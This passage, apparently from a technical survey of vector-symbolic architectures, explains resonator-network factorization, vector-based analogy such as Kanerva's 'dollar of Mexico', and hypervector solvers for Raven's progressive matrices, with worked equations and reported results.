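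When the number of combinations is well below the network's capacity, it can often find the right factors even after 30 percent of the components of s have flipped.

### Using noise and restarts to escape cycles

Hardware noise makes sums harder to read, but it can help a resonator network by knocking it out of a cycle. In *In-memory factorization of holographic perceptual representations*, Langenegger, Karunaratne and colleagues (2022) ran the search on two IBM chips that store the codebook in phase-change memory, a material whose electrical conductance encodes each value. The chips compute all the dot products at once by passing currents through the stored codebook, and variations between devices make the scores slightly random. The researchers also added a threshold that sets weak scores to zero, removing unlikely candidates from the next guess.

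They tested vectors of 256 components with three codebooks of 256 entries, which give 16.8 million combinations. The original network would need about 3,800 components for a problem of this size, according to Kent and colleagues' fitted curve. With 256, it solved none of 5,000 problems. The chips solved 99.71 percent, in 3,312 cycles on average. That is about 2.5 million dot products per problem, only about seven times fewer than testing every combination would take.

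It is unclear how much of the improvement came from noise. A noise-free digital design with the same threshold solved 95.76 percent of the problems, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the threshold. However, a separate simulation of the chips solved only 25.4 percent when the noise was set to zero. Noise also helps less in larger systems. With 512 components and 512 entries per codebook, simulations of the noisy and noise-free designs both solved every problem, and noise reduced the average number of cycles only from 6,554 to 6,185. Langenegger and colleagues estimate that the noisy hardware would still use about a twelfth of the energy.

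*H3DFact* (2024) uses device noise for the same purpose in a design for a three-dimensional chip. *Factorizers for Distributed Sparse Block Codes* (Hersche, Terzić and colleagues, 2023) combines a threshold with random sampling to factor sparse vectors.

Software can restart the search instead. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) describes a system that represents a target point as a product of three vectors and factors that product to find an arm configuration. If the search has not converged after 50 cycles, or the proposed configuration does not match the target closely enough, the system restarts with random vectors for some of the factors. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) also uses restarts, on vectors with more than 131,072 components in its largest tests. It defines capacity as the point where the search solves half of the problems, so its figures are not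 comparable with capacities measured at 99 percent accuracy.

*FactorHD* (2025) changes the encoding by adding an extra bundled term that makes factoring easier. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the largest codebook, whereas the paper says that the running times of resonator networks and the in-memory method grow faster than the square of that size. In its tests, the resonator network failed at a million combinations, and the in-memory method's accuracy fell below 99 percent at a trillion. The methods are not directly comparable, because FactorHD relies on a term that an ordinary product lacks.

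### Factoring images into objects and poses

An image of a coloured object combines several causes, including its shape, colour and position. If a system can encode the image as a product with one factor for each cause, a resonator network can recover the factors. Frady, Kent and colleagues tested this on images with one to three handwritten digits, each in one of seven colours and one of nine positions. They trained a neural network on 100,000 labelled images to produce the correct 500-component hypervector for each scene.

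The vector for a scene with several digits is a sum of products, one for each digit. The resonator network settles on one digit, and the program subtracts that digit's product from the sum and runs the network again to find the next. This worked even when the trained network's vectors contained considerable errors, though the errors grew with the number of digits. Each digit had only 630 possible combinations of attributes, so a program could have tested them all with little computation. The designers also chose the attributes and supplied their values for every training image.

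Langenegger and colleagues used a similar arrangement on 1,000 images from RAVEN, a collection of visual reasoning puzzles. Each image contained one object, with 1,200 possible combinations of position, colour, size and type. Their system identified the attributes with 99.42 percent accuracy, but they did not use it to solve the puzzles.

Designers can avoid training by choosing an encoding in which binding moves the image. In *Neuromorphic Visual Scene Understanding with Resonator Networks*, Renner, Supic and colleagues (2022) encode each pixel so that binding the image to another vector shifts it horizontally or vertically. For rotation and scaling, they convert the image to log-polar coordinates, which describe each point by its angle and the logarithm of its distance from the centre. Rotating the image then shifts every angle by the same amount, and scaling it shifts every logarithm by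 the same amount, so binding can represent both changes.

Shifting and rotating an image generally gives different results depending on the order, so one set of coordinates cannot handle both. Renner and colleagues use a resonator network with two parts. One estimates colour and position in ordinary coordinates, while the other estimates shape, rotation and scale in log-polar coordinates. The two parts exchange guesses through a fixed transformation.

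In one experiment, a network used vectors of 50,000 components to factor artificial images of coloured letters. It received no labelled training images, but its designers supplied the 26 letter shapes, the seven colours, the pixel encoding and the coordinate transformation. They also processed the letter shapes to remove similarities between them, although rotated letters can still resemble each other. In one failure, the network identified the arches of an "m" as a rotated "s" and the remainder as an "a". These wrong factors matched the image about as well as the right ones, so the multiplication check would not have exposed the mistake.

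In *Compositional Factorization of Visual Scenes with Convolutional Sparse Coding and Resonator Networks*, Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues (2024) replace raw pixels with a small number of active features learned from images. They report that this increases capacity and makes combinations less likely to interfere with each other.

### Estimating a camera's own motion

A moving camera sees the same scene shifted and turned, so factoring each new view can reveal how the camera moved. *Visual Odometry with Neuromorphic Resonator Networks* (Renner, Supic and colleagues, 2022) uses the first view as a map and factors later views into that map, a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a rotation. Consecutive views are similar, so the network starts each search from its previous estimate. The program also adds new parts of the scene to the map. When Renner and colleagues turned off these updates, tracking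 failed whenever the original scene moved out of view, but recovered when it returned.

They tested the system on a 60-second recording of geometric shapes on a wall, made by quickly turning an event-based camera by hand. Each pixel in such a camera reports only changes in brightness. The system's median error was 3.5 degrees, compared with 5 degrees for the best trained neural network in the comparison. When the system used the same calibration data as that network, its error was 4.7 degrees, so most of its advantage disappeared.

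In a second recording, the camera moved sideways and towards and away from the wall. The error was 0.53 percent of the distance travelled, close to the 0.41 to 0.5 percent of the best systems that combined an event camera with motion sensors. In a test with a robot arm moving over a table, the median errors were 1.7 centimetres and 1.5 degrees, and removing a bowl from the table partway through barely affected them.

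Renner and colleagues did not train the network, but after each recording they used part of the true camera path to correct the estimates for delay, scale and orientation. The encoding and the coordinate transformation were again designed by hand. The method assumes a flat, mostly static scene and estimates only three or four of the six ways a camera can move or turn. All the motion results come from simulations on an ordinary processor. Renner and colleagues also ran a smaller letter-recognition network on Intel's Loihi, a chip that computes with brief pulses like those of neurons. Loihi was slower than the ordinary processor but used far less energy.

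## How is an analogy solved with vector operations?

Solving an analogy between two structures means finding which part of one corresponds to a given part of the other. The field's standard example is "What is the dollar of Mexico?", which a program can answer with two bindings and a cleanup.

### The dollar of Mexico in full

In the 2009 tutorial, Kanerva gave each country a record with two fields, its name and its currency. Kanerva (2010), in *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"*, added a third for the capital. Let n, c and m be the role vectors for name, capital and money. The American fillers are u (USA), w (Washington) and d (dollar), and the Mexican ones are x (Mexico), y (Mexico City) and p (peso). In MAP, the records are

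US = n ∘ u + c ∘ w + m ∘ d

MX = n ∘ x + c ∘ y + m ∘ p

Binding the two records gives a mapping vector, F = US ∘ MX. Each of the three American pairs multiplies each of the three Mexican pairs, so F has nine terms. Matching roles cancel, so m ∘ d ∘ m ∘ p, for example, equals d ∘ p. F is therefore the sum of u ∘ x + w ∘ y + d ∘ p, which joins each American item to its Mexican counterpart, and six terms whose roles don't match.

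To find the dollar's counterpart, the program binds F with d. The result is the sum of the nine products in this table:

| d ∘ US ∘ MX | n ∘ x | c ∘ y | m ∘ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ∘ u | d ∘ u ∘ x | d ∘ n ∘ u ∘ c ∘ y | d ∘ n ∘ u ∘ m ∘ p |
| c ∘ w | d ∘ c ∘ w ∘ n ∘ x | d ∘ w ∘ y | d ∘ c ∘ w ∘ m ∘ p |
| m ∘ d | m ∘ n ∘ x | m ∘ c ∘ y | **p** |

Both copies of m and both copies of d cancel in the bottom right cell, which leaves the peso. The other eight terms are products of three or five vectors and resemble nothing in the codebook, so cleanup returns the peso. Binding F with w would give Mexico City, and binding it with p would give the dollar, because the mapping works in both directions.

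The answer has a cosine of about 0.33 with the peso, since the peso is one of nine terms of equal length. With 10,000 components, the capacity formula gives a gap of √(10,000/17), or about 24 standard deviations, between the peso's score and any wrong entry's, so an error is practically impossible. Even with 1,000 codebook entries, about 370 components would keep the error rate below 1 percent.

A tutorial in the software package HyperdimensionalComputing.jl replicates the example with 10,000 components. It clips each record to +1 and −1, which lowers the expected cosine to 0.25, but the program still matches the dollar to the peso. It also correctly does not match the dollar to the krona after the tutorial adds a record for Sweden. *Sparse binding demo* sets up the same three-field example in sparse block codes with 2,000 components.

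Larger records are more prone to error, because the number of terms is the square of the number of fields. With 10,000 components and 1,000 codebook entries, Frady and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of nearly 100 percent for ten fields, 95 percent for 20 and about 53 percent for 30. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, assumes a more cautious limit of about ten vectors in a sum with 10,000 components. The three-field example has nine terms, so it is just within that limit.

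A program can avoid the squared growth by working in two steps. It binds the American record with the dollar and cleans up the result to get the role vector for money, then uses that role to query the Mexican record. Each step has only as many terms as the record has fields. The shortcut interested Kanerva because the program never has to recover the role.

The shortcut can also fail when two records share a filler. Ecuador uses the US dollar, so its money pair is identical to the American one, and multiplying the two pairs gives a vector of ones, which leaves anything bound to it unchanged. The result of a query for the Washington of Ecuador therefore contains Quito and Washington with equal weight. Excluding the queried item from the possible answers would leave Quito, but the same rule would give the wrong result for the dollar of Ecuador.

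### Inferring something new

The peso was already in the Mexican record, so the program only had to retrieve it. Kanerva's tutorial also shows how to infer a new statement. It uses the rule that if one person is the mother of a second, and the second is the father of a third, then the first is the third's grandmother. To get a vector for this rule, the program takes one family, adds the vectors for the two premises, and binds the sum to the vector for the conclusion.

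Binding the rule to the sum of "Anna is the mother of Bill" and "Bill is the father of Cid" gives a vector that is closer to "Anna is the grandmother of Cid" than to any other relation among the three people. In unclipped MAP, the expected cosine is about 0.22. Statements with only one of the two people correct, such as "Bill is the grandmother of Cid", have an expected cosine of about 0.11. Adding rules from more families improves the result.

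The same method fails for "a brother of a brother is a brother". The premises and the conclusion use the same relation, so the rule contains the vector of ones, which copies the premises into the answer. Kanerva found that the premise "b is a brother of c" then scores higher than the intended conclusion about a and c.

### Who supplies the correspondence?

The main objection to the country example is that its designer had already matched the two records by using the same vector for the currency role in both. The dollar and the peso therefore correspond before the program calculates anything. If two people built the records separately, they would draw different random vectors, m and m′, for that role. The term that gave the peso would then become m ∘ m′ ∘ p, which is noise, and the program's answer would be no better than a guess.

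The two role vectors don't have to be identical. If m and m′ had a cosine of 0.5, the peso's score would be half as high, but with 10,000 components it would still be about 12 standard deviations above the wrong answers. A system that learned similar vectors for similar roles could therefore connect records from different sources. In Kanerva's example, the designer makes this connection possible by using the same role vectors in both records.

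Kanerva also describes a version without abstract roles, in which familiar items serve as prototypes for new ones. The American record is u + d, and the Mexican record is u ∘ x + d ∘ p. Binding the Mexican record with d gives the peso plus one noise term. Kanerva compares this use of prototypes to how children understand other people's mothers through their own and how language learners translate into their native language. However, this version is even more open to the objection as a model of finding correspondences, because the designer binds the dollar directly to the peso.

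### Adding offsets between word vectors

A better-known way of solving analogies with vectors uses no records or roles. Word2Vec, introduced in 2013, learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. Arithmetic on these vectors can answer questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" The program calculates king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen".

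Word2Vec adds the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king", without any binding. This works only if training has placed the words so that pairs with the same relation have similar offsets. Random hypervectors aren't arranged this way, so dollar − USA + Mexico would have a cosine of about 0.58 with both the dollar and Mexico, but about 0 with the peso. Kanerva's method works with random vectors because its records contain the facts, whereas Word2Vec has to learn its regularities from text.

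Success on word analogies is weaker evidence of reasoning than it first seemed. Evaluators usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, because otherwise the nearest word to "king" − "man" + "woman" is often "king" itself. If the vectors for "man" and "woman" are close together, subtracting one and adding the other barely changes the vector for "king". The program can then get the right answer just because "queen" is close to "king".

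The choice of questions also matters. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) point out that the two best-known English test sets consist largely of questions about word forms, such as "member is to members as fact is to facts". People find these trivially easy, because anyone who knows that "try" becomes "trying" can turn the invented verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means. Questions about meaning require more understanding, but open-ended ones are hard to score because they often have several defensible answers.

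*Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace* (2024) combines learned or designed similarity with binding. It draws on the theory of conceptual spaces, which represents concepts as points in a space whose dimensions are properties, and uses hypervectors to carry out the theory's methods for solving several types of analogy. The paper is a proof of concept with experiments in toy domains.

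### What counts as an analogy?

The best-known psychological account of analogy is Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, introduced in 1983. Petersen and colleagues explain it by comparing an atom to the solar system. An electron and a planet differ in size and most other attributes, which are properties of single objects. But an electron orbits a nucleus as a planet orbits the sun, so the two systems share a relation.

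Gentner uses these two kinds of similarity to distinguish an analogy from other comparisons, though the distinctions are matters of degree. In an analogy, the relations match but most attributes do not. If both match, the two things are literally similar, and if only the attributes match, the resemblance is mere appearance.

According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer to map connected systems of relations. For example, in the statement that a force between two bodies causes one to orbit the other, "causes" is itself a relation, and it connects the force to the orbit. A mapping that preserves this connection is better than one that preserves several unconnected facts. By this standard, the dollar of Mexico is a shallow analogy, because the records list three facts about each country without connecting them.

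Most theories divide analogical reasoning into at least three stages. Retrieval finds a useful source case in memory, mapping matches its parts to parts of the target, and application uses those matches, for instance to infer something new about the target. The question about Mexico names both countries, so no retrieval is needed, and their shared roles already determine most of the mapping.

Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) argue from research on analogy that human cognition needs structured representations of relations, and that distributed representations are not enough to explain it. Hypervectors are distributed, but binding lets them represent relations as well. Whether that is enough depends on how well programs can retrieve and map such vectors when their roles do not already match.

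### Retrieving a similar case

People prefer analogies based on shared relations, but Petersen and colleagues note that surface similarity strongly affects which cases people remember. A vector model can reproduce both tendencies, depending on the encoding. For example, the vector for the story "a dog chases a cat, which makes the cat flee from the dog" is the sum of six terms, three for the action, agent and object of the cause and three for those of the effect.

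"A lawyer chases a thief, which makes the thief flee from the lawyer" shares two of its six terms with the original, the ones for chasing and fleeing, so the cosine between their vectors is about 0.33. "A cat flees from a dog, which makes the dog chase the cat" has the same characters and actions as the original but reverses cause and effect. None of its six terms match, so the cosine is about 0. Sentences that share structure therefore have more similar vectors than sentences that only share words.

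A designer can make surface similarity count for more by adding the unbound vectors for the four main words. Each story then has ten terms. The lawyer story and the reversed story each share four terms with the original, so both have a cosine of 0.4 with it. Giving the unbound words more weight would make the reversed story the better match.

Plate used holographic reduced representations (HRR) to build a model that retrieves cases in a single step. Plate also encoded pairs of geometric shapes from an earlier experiment in which shared relations affected how similar people judged things to be. Emruli and Sandin (2013), in *Analogical Mapping with Sparse Distributed Memory*, report that the similarities between Plate's vectors were consistent with those judgements. This supports using one similarity calculation for objects and relations together. However, the result also depends on encoding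 choices, as the two versions of the dog story show.

### Mapping with a network of candidate pairs

*Integrating Structure and Meaning* (Eliasmith and Thagard, 2001) presents DRAMA, a program that models the mapping stage. DRAMA represents statements as HRR vectors of 512 components and tries to satisfy several soft constraints at once: similar things should correspond, each item should have only one counterpart, and if two statements correspond, so should their parts. It can also favour statements that matter for the task.

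One of their examples compares the pang of seeing a beautiful woman to the pain of Cupid's arrow. In the source, a heart feels an arrow, the heart hurts, and the first event causes the second. In the target, an observer sees radiant beauty and has a pang, again with the first event causing the second. DRAMA handles the example as follows:

1. It compares every source statement with every target statement. The two causal statements are the most similar because both contain "cause", so the program creates a unit for that pair.
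2. It unbinds the two statements and creates units for the pairs of parts that have the same role. This pairs the two causes and the two effects. Unbinding these in turn pairs the arrow with the beauty, the heart with the observer, and feeling with seeing.
3. It adds positive links between pairs that support each other and negative links between pairs that give one item two counterparts.
4. It updates all the units repeatedly until the network settles on a consistent set of pairs.

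The vectors for "arrow" and "radiant beauty" are random and unrelated, so the program has to find this correspondence from the positions of the two items in the larger structure. That goes further than the country example. But Eliasmith and Thagard encode both stories by hand with the same general roles, such as agent and object, and the same vector for "cause", so the program doesn't have to discover that the arrow and the beauty play comparable roles in their own statements.

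Eliasmith and Thagard report that DRAMA accounts for more features of human analogy-making than ACME, the earlier model they based it on. DRAMA uses meaning and structure together from the start, whereas ACME uses meaning only after building its network. DRAMA still represents each candidate pair as a single unit in an ordinary network, because also encoding the pairs as vectors would have demanded too much of the researchers' hardware.

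### Mapping graphs without shared roles

Gayler and Levy (2009), in *A Distributed Basis for Analogical Mapping*, objected that DRAMA has to take both structures apart and build a new network for each problem. They considered this implausible for a brain that makes analogies all the time. Their method keeps every candidate pair in a single MAP vector and uses the same circuit for every problem.

They treat mapping as the task of matching the points of one graph to those of another so that connected points match connected points. In their test, one graph has the points A, B, C and D, and the other has P, Q, R and S. All eight points have unrelated random vectors, which give no clue about which points correspond.

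The program begins with every possible match:

x = (A + B + C + D) ∘ (P + Q + R + S)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs, from A ∘ P to D ∘ S. A second vector, w, records which matches are compatible. The program builds w by binding the sum of one graph's connections to the sum of the other's, doing the same for the missing connections, and adding the two results. For example, if A is unconnected to B and P is unconnected to Q, w contains A ∘ B ∘ P ∘ Q.

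Binding x with w passes support from each match to the ones compatible with it:

(A ∘ P) ∘ (A ∘ B ∘ P ∘ Q) = B ∘ Q

A match between A and P thus adds weight to a match between B and Q. The program then strengthens the matches that appear in both x and this new vector. Gayler and Levy do this by permuting the two vectors differently before multiplying them, because multiplying them directly would cancel each shared match (B ∘ Q ∘ B ∘ Q is a vector of ones). They then multiply the result by a stored vector that restores the shared matches and turns everything else into noise. To reduce the noise, the program adds up the results of 50 versions of this step, each with different permutations. It then cleans up the sum and repeats the cycle.

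The correct matches are A with P and B with Q. C and D can match R and S in either order because the graphs are symmetrical. With 10,000 components, the program settled on one consistent set of four matches in fewer than 100 cycles. An existing method that gives each match its own number behaved similarly on the same problem, though its final weights were cleaner.

This most directly answers the objection about shared roles, since the program finds the correspondence from the pattern of connections alone. In a later presentation, Gayler (2020) describes the changing vector as a set of substitutions that evolves until it best transforms one graph into the other. But Gayler and Levy tested only this one pair of four-point graphs and left larger graphs to future work.

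Larger graphs could be a serious problem. In Gayler and Levy's example, w has 20 terms, so binding it with x produces 320 products before any cancel. For two graphs of ten points with about half of the possible connections, the same step produces over 100,000 products. The method that gives each match its own number has handled graphs with more than 65,000 points. Gayler and Levy also say that matching graphs is not a realistic model of human analogy by itself, because it leaves open what information the graphs should contain.

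### Learning a mapping from examples

A program can also learn to transform one kind of statement into another. Kanerva (1998) built a mapping vector that turns new instances of "mother of" into "parent of". Emruli and Sandin extended this to many relations. One of their examples is that if a circle is above a square, the square is below the circle.

The vector a + a₁ ∘ s + a₂ ∘ t encodes "s is above t", and b + b₁ ∘ t + b₂ ∘ s encodes "t is below s". The vectors s and t stand for shapes, a and b name the relations, and the numbered vectors are the relations' roles. Binding the two statements gives nine terms. The shapes cancel in a₁ ∘ b₂ and a₂ ∘ b₁ and never appear in a ∘ b, so these three terms are the same for every pair of shapes and grow stronger when the program adds up several examples. The other six depend on the particular shapes and become background noise.

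The algebra also shows why one example is not enough to generalise. Without clipping, the right answer for two new shapes and the memorised answer for the old shapes both score 3D after one example, where D is the number of components. After three examples, the right answer scores 9D and each memorised answer scores 5D. Emruli and Sandin clip their vectors, but they found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 components. After one or two examples, the system could recall what it had learned but usually could not generalise. After three, it generalised correctly.

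Adding every example to one vector would mix unrelated relations, so Emruli and Sandin use sparse distributed memory, an earlier design by Kanerva that spreads each stored vector over several locations. Each location has a fixed random address, and an input activates the locations whose addresses are most similar to it. Statements about the same relation are similar, so they tend to activate the same locations, where their examples add up. The memory also makes the mapping one-way. A simple mapping vector that turns "mother of" into "parent of" would also turn "parent of" into "mother of", even though not every parent is a mother.

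In one test with 100 locations, an input activated a quarter of them. After 30 examples of the above–below relation, the system chose the right answer for new shapes more than 99.9 percent of the time, though from only four candidate statements. Emruli and Sandin also stored up to ten relations in one memory. With ten examples of each relation and 100 locations, it made the fewest errors on new cases when an input activated about a fifth of the locations. When too few are active, the examples hardly combine and the system mostly memorises, while too many active locations cause unrelated relations to interfere.

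Emruli, Gayler and Sandin (2013) applied the same combination to inference as well as mapping in *Analogical mapping and inference with binary spatter codes and sparse distributed memory*. Because the system learns from examples, a designer doesn't have to write out each mapping vector. The designer still has to supply the shared roles, since every training and test statement about a relation uses the same vectors for its name and its two roles. The system learns to match the upper shape in one statement with the upper shape in the other, using role labels the designer has already assigned.

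Emruli and Sandin acknowledge this as part of the "encoding problem" of turning raw sensory input into structures with objects, relations and roles without a person to interpret the input. They point out that most demonstrations use structures built by hand, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from the method rather than the encoding. Gayler and Levy's program doesn't need matching role vectors, but someone still has to supply the points and connections, and it has only handled four points per graph. DRAMA and the learned mappings work with richer statements but rely on roles that both sides of the analogy share.

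## How well do these systems do on tests of abstract reasoning?

The programs in the previous section solved analogies that their designers had chosen. Raven's progressive matrices are a more independent test, since psychologists devised them for people and many kinds of AI system have attempted them. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid of panels containing simple shapes. The last panel is blank, and the test-taker has to choose the panel that completes the pattern.

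Psychologists have used Raven's Progressive Matrices since the 1930s to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It tests analogy because the rule that relates the panels in the first two rows must also relate those in the third.

### The RAVEN puzzles

AI researchers mostly use computer-generated matrices. The RAVEN dataset has 70,000 of them, divided equally among seven layouts. Panels in the simplest layout have one shape in the centre, while those in the most crowded have up to nine shapes in a grid. Each puzzle has eight candidate answers.

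Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven’s Progressive Matrices*, list the five attributes that matter: the number of shapes and their position, type, size and colour. There are five types, six sizes and ten shades of grey. One of four rules governs each attribute along the rows:

- **Constant:** the value stays the same.
- **Progression:** the value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step.
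- **Arithmetic:** the third value is the sum of the first two, or their difference.
- **Distribute three:** the same three values appear in every row, in a different order.

Suppose the shades in the first row are 8, 2 and 6, those in the second are 1, 0 and 1, and the third row begins with 8 and 7. The rule is subtraction, so the missing shade is 1.

A flaw in RAVEN lets a program find the answer without looking at the matrix. Each wrong candidate differs from the right answer in only one attribute, so the right answer is the candidate with the most common value of every attribute. One neural network, CoPINet, scored higher when given only the candidates. The I-RAVEN dataset removes this shortcut by generating more balanced candidates. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists CoPINet's accuracy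 as 91.4 percent on RAVEN and 46.1 percent on I-RAVEN.

A third dataset, I-RAVEN-X, has longer puzzles. In *Towards Learning to Reason*, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues kept the four rules and used one shape per panel, but increased the rows to ten panels and the range of values to as many as 1,000. In an addition puzzle, the last value is the sum of the nine before it.

### How a rule becomes a vector equation

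Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith built an early vector-based solver for Raven's matrices. According to Joffe and Eliasmith, the solver unbinds the vector for each cell from the vector for the next one, which gives a vector for the change between them. It averages these changes to get a rule vector, then binds that to the last known cell to predict the missing cell. Averaging strengthens what the changes have in common, much as adding up examples did for the mapping vectors in the previous section.

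Later systems encode numbers by repeated binding, as with the list positions described earlier. They represent the number v as zᵛ, which is v copies of a random vector z bound together. Binding two of these vectors therefore adds their numbers. For example, in a sparse block code, if z has its 1 at position 7 of a block, the number 8 has its 1 at position 56 and the number 2 at position 14. Binding them adds the positions to get 70, which is the position for 10.

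With this encoding, averaging works for a progression because every step of +1 gives the same change, z. It fails on the subtraction puzzle above. The five changes between neighbouring cells are −6, +4, −1, +1 and −1, so applying their average to the final 7 gives a blend of 1, 11, 6, 8 and 6, in which the wrong answer, 6, has twice the weight of the right answer, 1.

A separate formula for each rule avoids this problem. *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures* (Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas like those below. The cells of a row are a, b and c, the subscript is the row number, and x ⊘ y means unbinding y from x.

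| Rule | Missing value | Vector formula |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | b₃ | b₃ |
| Progression | b₃ + (b₃ − a₃) | b₃ ∘ (b₃ ⊘ a₃) |
| Addition | a₃ + b₃ | a₃ ∘ b₃ |
| Subtraction | a₃ − b₃ | a₃ ⊘ b₃ |
| Distribute three | (a₁ + b₁ + c₁) − (a₃ + b₃) | (a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁) ⊘ (a₃ ∘ b₃) |

The last formula works because every row has the same total. If the first row is 1, 4, 6 and the third begins with 4 and 6, the missing value is 11 − 10 = 1.

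### Solving the puzzles from images

The neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) of Hersche and colleagues combines these formulas with a neural network that reads the images.

NVSA represents a shape as the product of four vectors, one each for its type, size, colour and position, and a panel as the bundle of its shapes. Each of the 6,600 possible shapes (5 types × 6 sizes × 10 colours × 22 positions) has a vector of 512 components. ResNet-18, an image network, learns to turn a picture of a panel into the matching vector. Comparing this vector with all 6,600 shape vectors gives a probability for each value of each attribute.

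The reasoning part then converts the probabilities into a second set of vectors. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to shade 3 and 0.3 to shade 4, the vector is 0.7z³ + 0.3z⁴. Binding this to z² gives 0.7z⁵ + 0.3z⁶, so one operation adds 2 to both possible values.

To test for addition, the program binds the first two cells in each of the top two rows and compares the results with the third cells. It tests the other rules in similar ways, applies the most probable one to the bottom row, and picks the candidate closest to its prediction. For the distribute-three rule, it uses unrelated random vectors, because the numerical encoding would make the rows 1, 4, 6 and 2, 4, 5 look the same, since both add up to 11.

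NVSA's designers supplied the attributes, the encodings and a formula for every rule. Only the image network was trained, using the correct rule for each attribute as well as the correct answer. NVSA scored 87.7 percent on RAVEN and 88.1 percent on I-RAVEN. It doesn't benefit from the shortcut in RAVEN's answer choices, because it predicts the missing panel before comparing it with the candidates.

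NVSA's accuracy on I-RAVEN varied widely between layouts. It scored 99.8 percent when each panel had one central shape, but only 54.3 percent on the three-by-three grid. Most of the errors on the grid came from misreading the images. *Solving Raven’s Progressive Matrices via a Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture* (2023), a shorter paper by the same group, reports that training the image network on the correct attribute values raised the grid score to 97.1 percent and the average across layouts to 99.0 percent.

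The image network also had trouble with new combinations of familiar attributes. The product of the attribute vectors for a small red square is unlike the product for a large red square, so training on one does not help with the other. Adding the unbound attribute vectors to the product raised accuracy on unseen combinations, but to no more than 72 percent.

NVSA's clearest advantage is speed. Nine squares can be occupied in 511 ways, which gives about 265 million possible versions of the distribute-three rule for position. NVSA avoids checking them one by one by binding the three cells in each row. Binding ignores order, so rows with the same three arrangements have the same product. With attribute values supplied, NVSA solved 2,000 grid puzzles in 63 minutes with 96.9 percent accuracy. A full symbolic search took 10.7 days, or 244 times as long, and reached 97.5 percent. However, the symbolic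 system normally limits its search, which cut its time to about ten times NVSA's with a small loss of accuracy.

### Learning the rules

Learn-VRF, the system that Hersche and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns the rule formulas from examples. Its designers noticed that all the formulas fit one template:

(c₁ ∘ c₂ ∘ c₃) ⊘ (c₄ ∘ c₅ ∘ c₆)

Each c stands for one of the known cells or for the identity vector, which leaves a product unchanged. Learning a rule means choosing what goes in each of the six slots. A program can't adjust these choices gradually, so Learn-VRF fills each slot with a weighted average of all the options and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

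People can read the learned rules by taking the option with the largest weight in each slot. One rule was (b₃ ∘ a₃ ∘ a₃) ⊘ a₃, which simplifies to a₃ ∘ b₃, or addition. Another was (c₁ ∘ a₃ ∘ b₃) ⊘ (b₃ ∘ a₁). In numbers, this is a₃ + (c₁ − a₁), so the rule adds the change across the first row to the first cell of the third. This formula is correct for progression but differs from the one in the table above.

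Learn-VRF scored 84.1 percent on I-RAVEN with about 5,000 adjustable weights, using the correct attribute values from the dataset rather than processing images. It scored 81.0 percent after a single pass through the training data. It was nearly perfect on layouts where position does not vary, but scored only 50.9 percent on the three-by-three grid. No sequence of binding and unbinding in the template can express arithmetic on positions, which combines sets of occupied squares.

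Learn-VRF was between 98.8 and 100 percent accurate on combinations of rules and attributes that were missing from its training data, while a conventional neural network scored between 15 and 75 percent. For example, Learn-VRF could apply addition to colour after seeing addition only with size. It can transfer rules because it uses the same number vectors and the same rules for every attribute.

In *Towards Learning Abductive Reasoning using VSA Distributed Representations*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2024) point out that the slots in this design refer to fixed cells such as a₃, so the system has to learn a separate set of rules for each row, and nothing makes the three sets agree. Their system, the Abductive Rule Learner with Context-awareness (ARLC), refers instead to the current row and the other rows, so one set of rules works for all three rows.

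The second weakness is that a rule can fit the first two rows by accident. Take these rows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 2 | ? |

Addition fits both complete rows and gives 5. But each of those rows also adds up to 18, so the numerical formula for distribute three fits them just as well and gives 13. ARLC uses a 12-slot template, which leaves room for extra terms that help rule out such coincidences.

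Designers can program ARLC's rules by hand, let it learn them, or do both. It has five rules, each with 12 slots and eight options per slot, for a total of only 480 adjustable weights. On puzzles with one central shape, the learned version scored 98.4 percent and the programmed version 99.6 percent. Further training did not damage the programmed rules.

Sun and colleagues' system, Rel-SAR, again works from images and also handles positions. It searches for three powers p, q and r that make aᵖ ∘ bᑫ ∘ cʳ the same in every row. In the first example, the powers −1, +1 and +1 work, because −8 + 2 + 6 and −1 + 0 + 1 are both 0. The missing value must then be 1, because −8 + 7 + 1 = 0. A neural network learns to predict the powers. For positions, the system uses vectors that repeat after nine steps, so that one binding moves every shape around the grid. It also uses a second formula for logical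 operations on positions, such as combining two sets of squares.

The table compares what each system's designers supplied with what it learned. The scores are averages over all seven I-RAVEN layouts.

| System | Supplied | Learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVSA | attributes, encodings, all rule formulas, rule labels in training | how to read images | 88.1% from images |
| Learn-VRF | attribute values, encoding, six-slot template, number of rules | what goes in each slot | 84.1% from attribute values |
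| ARLC | attribute values, encoding, 12-slot template, number of rules | what goes in each slot | 92.4% from attribute values |
| Rel-SAR | attributes, encodings, two general formulas, rule labels in training on images | how to read images, the powers in the formulas | 98.0% from images, 99.2% from attribute values |

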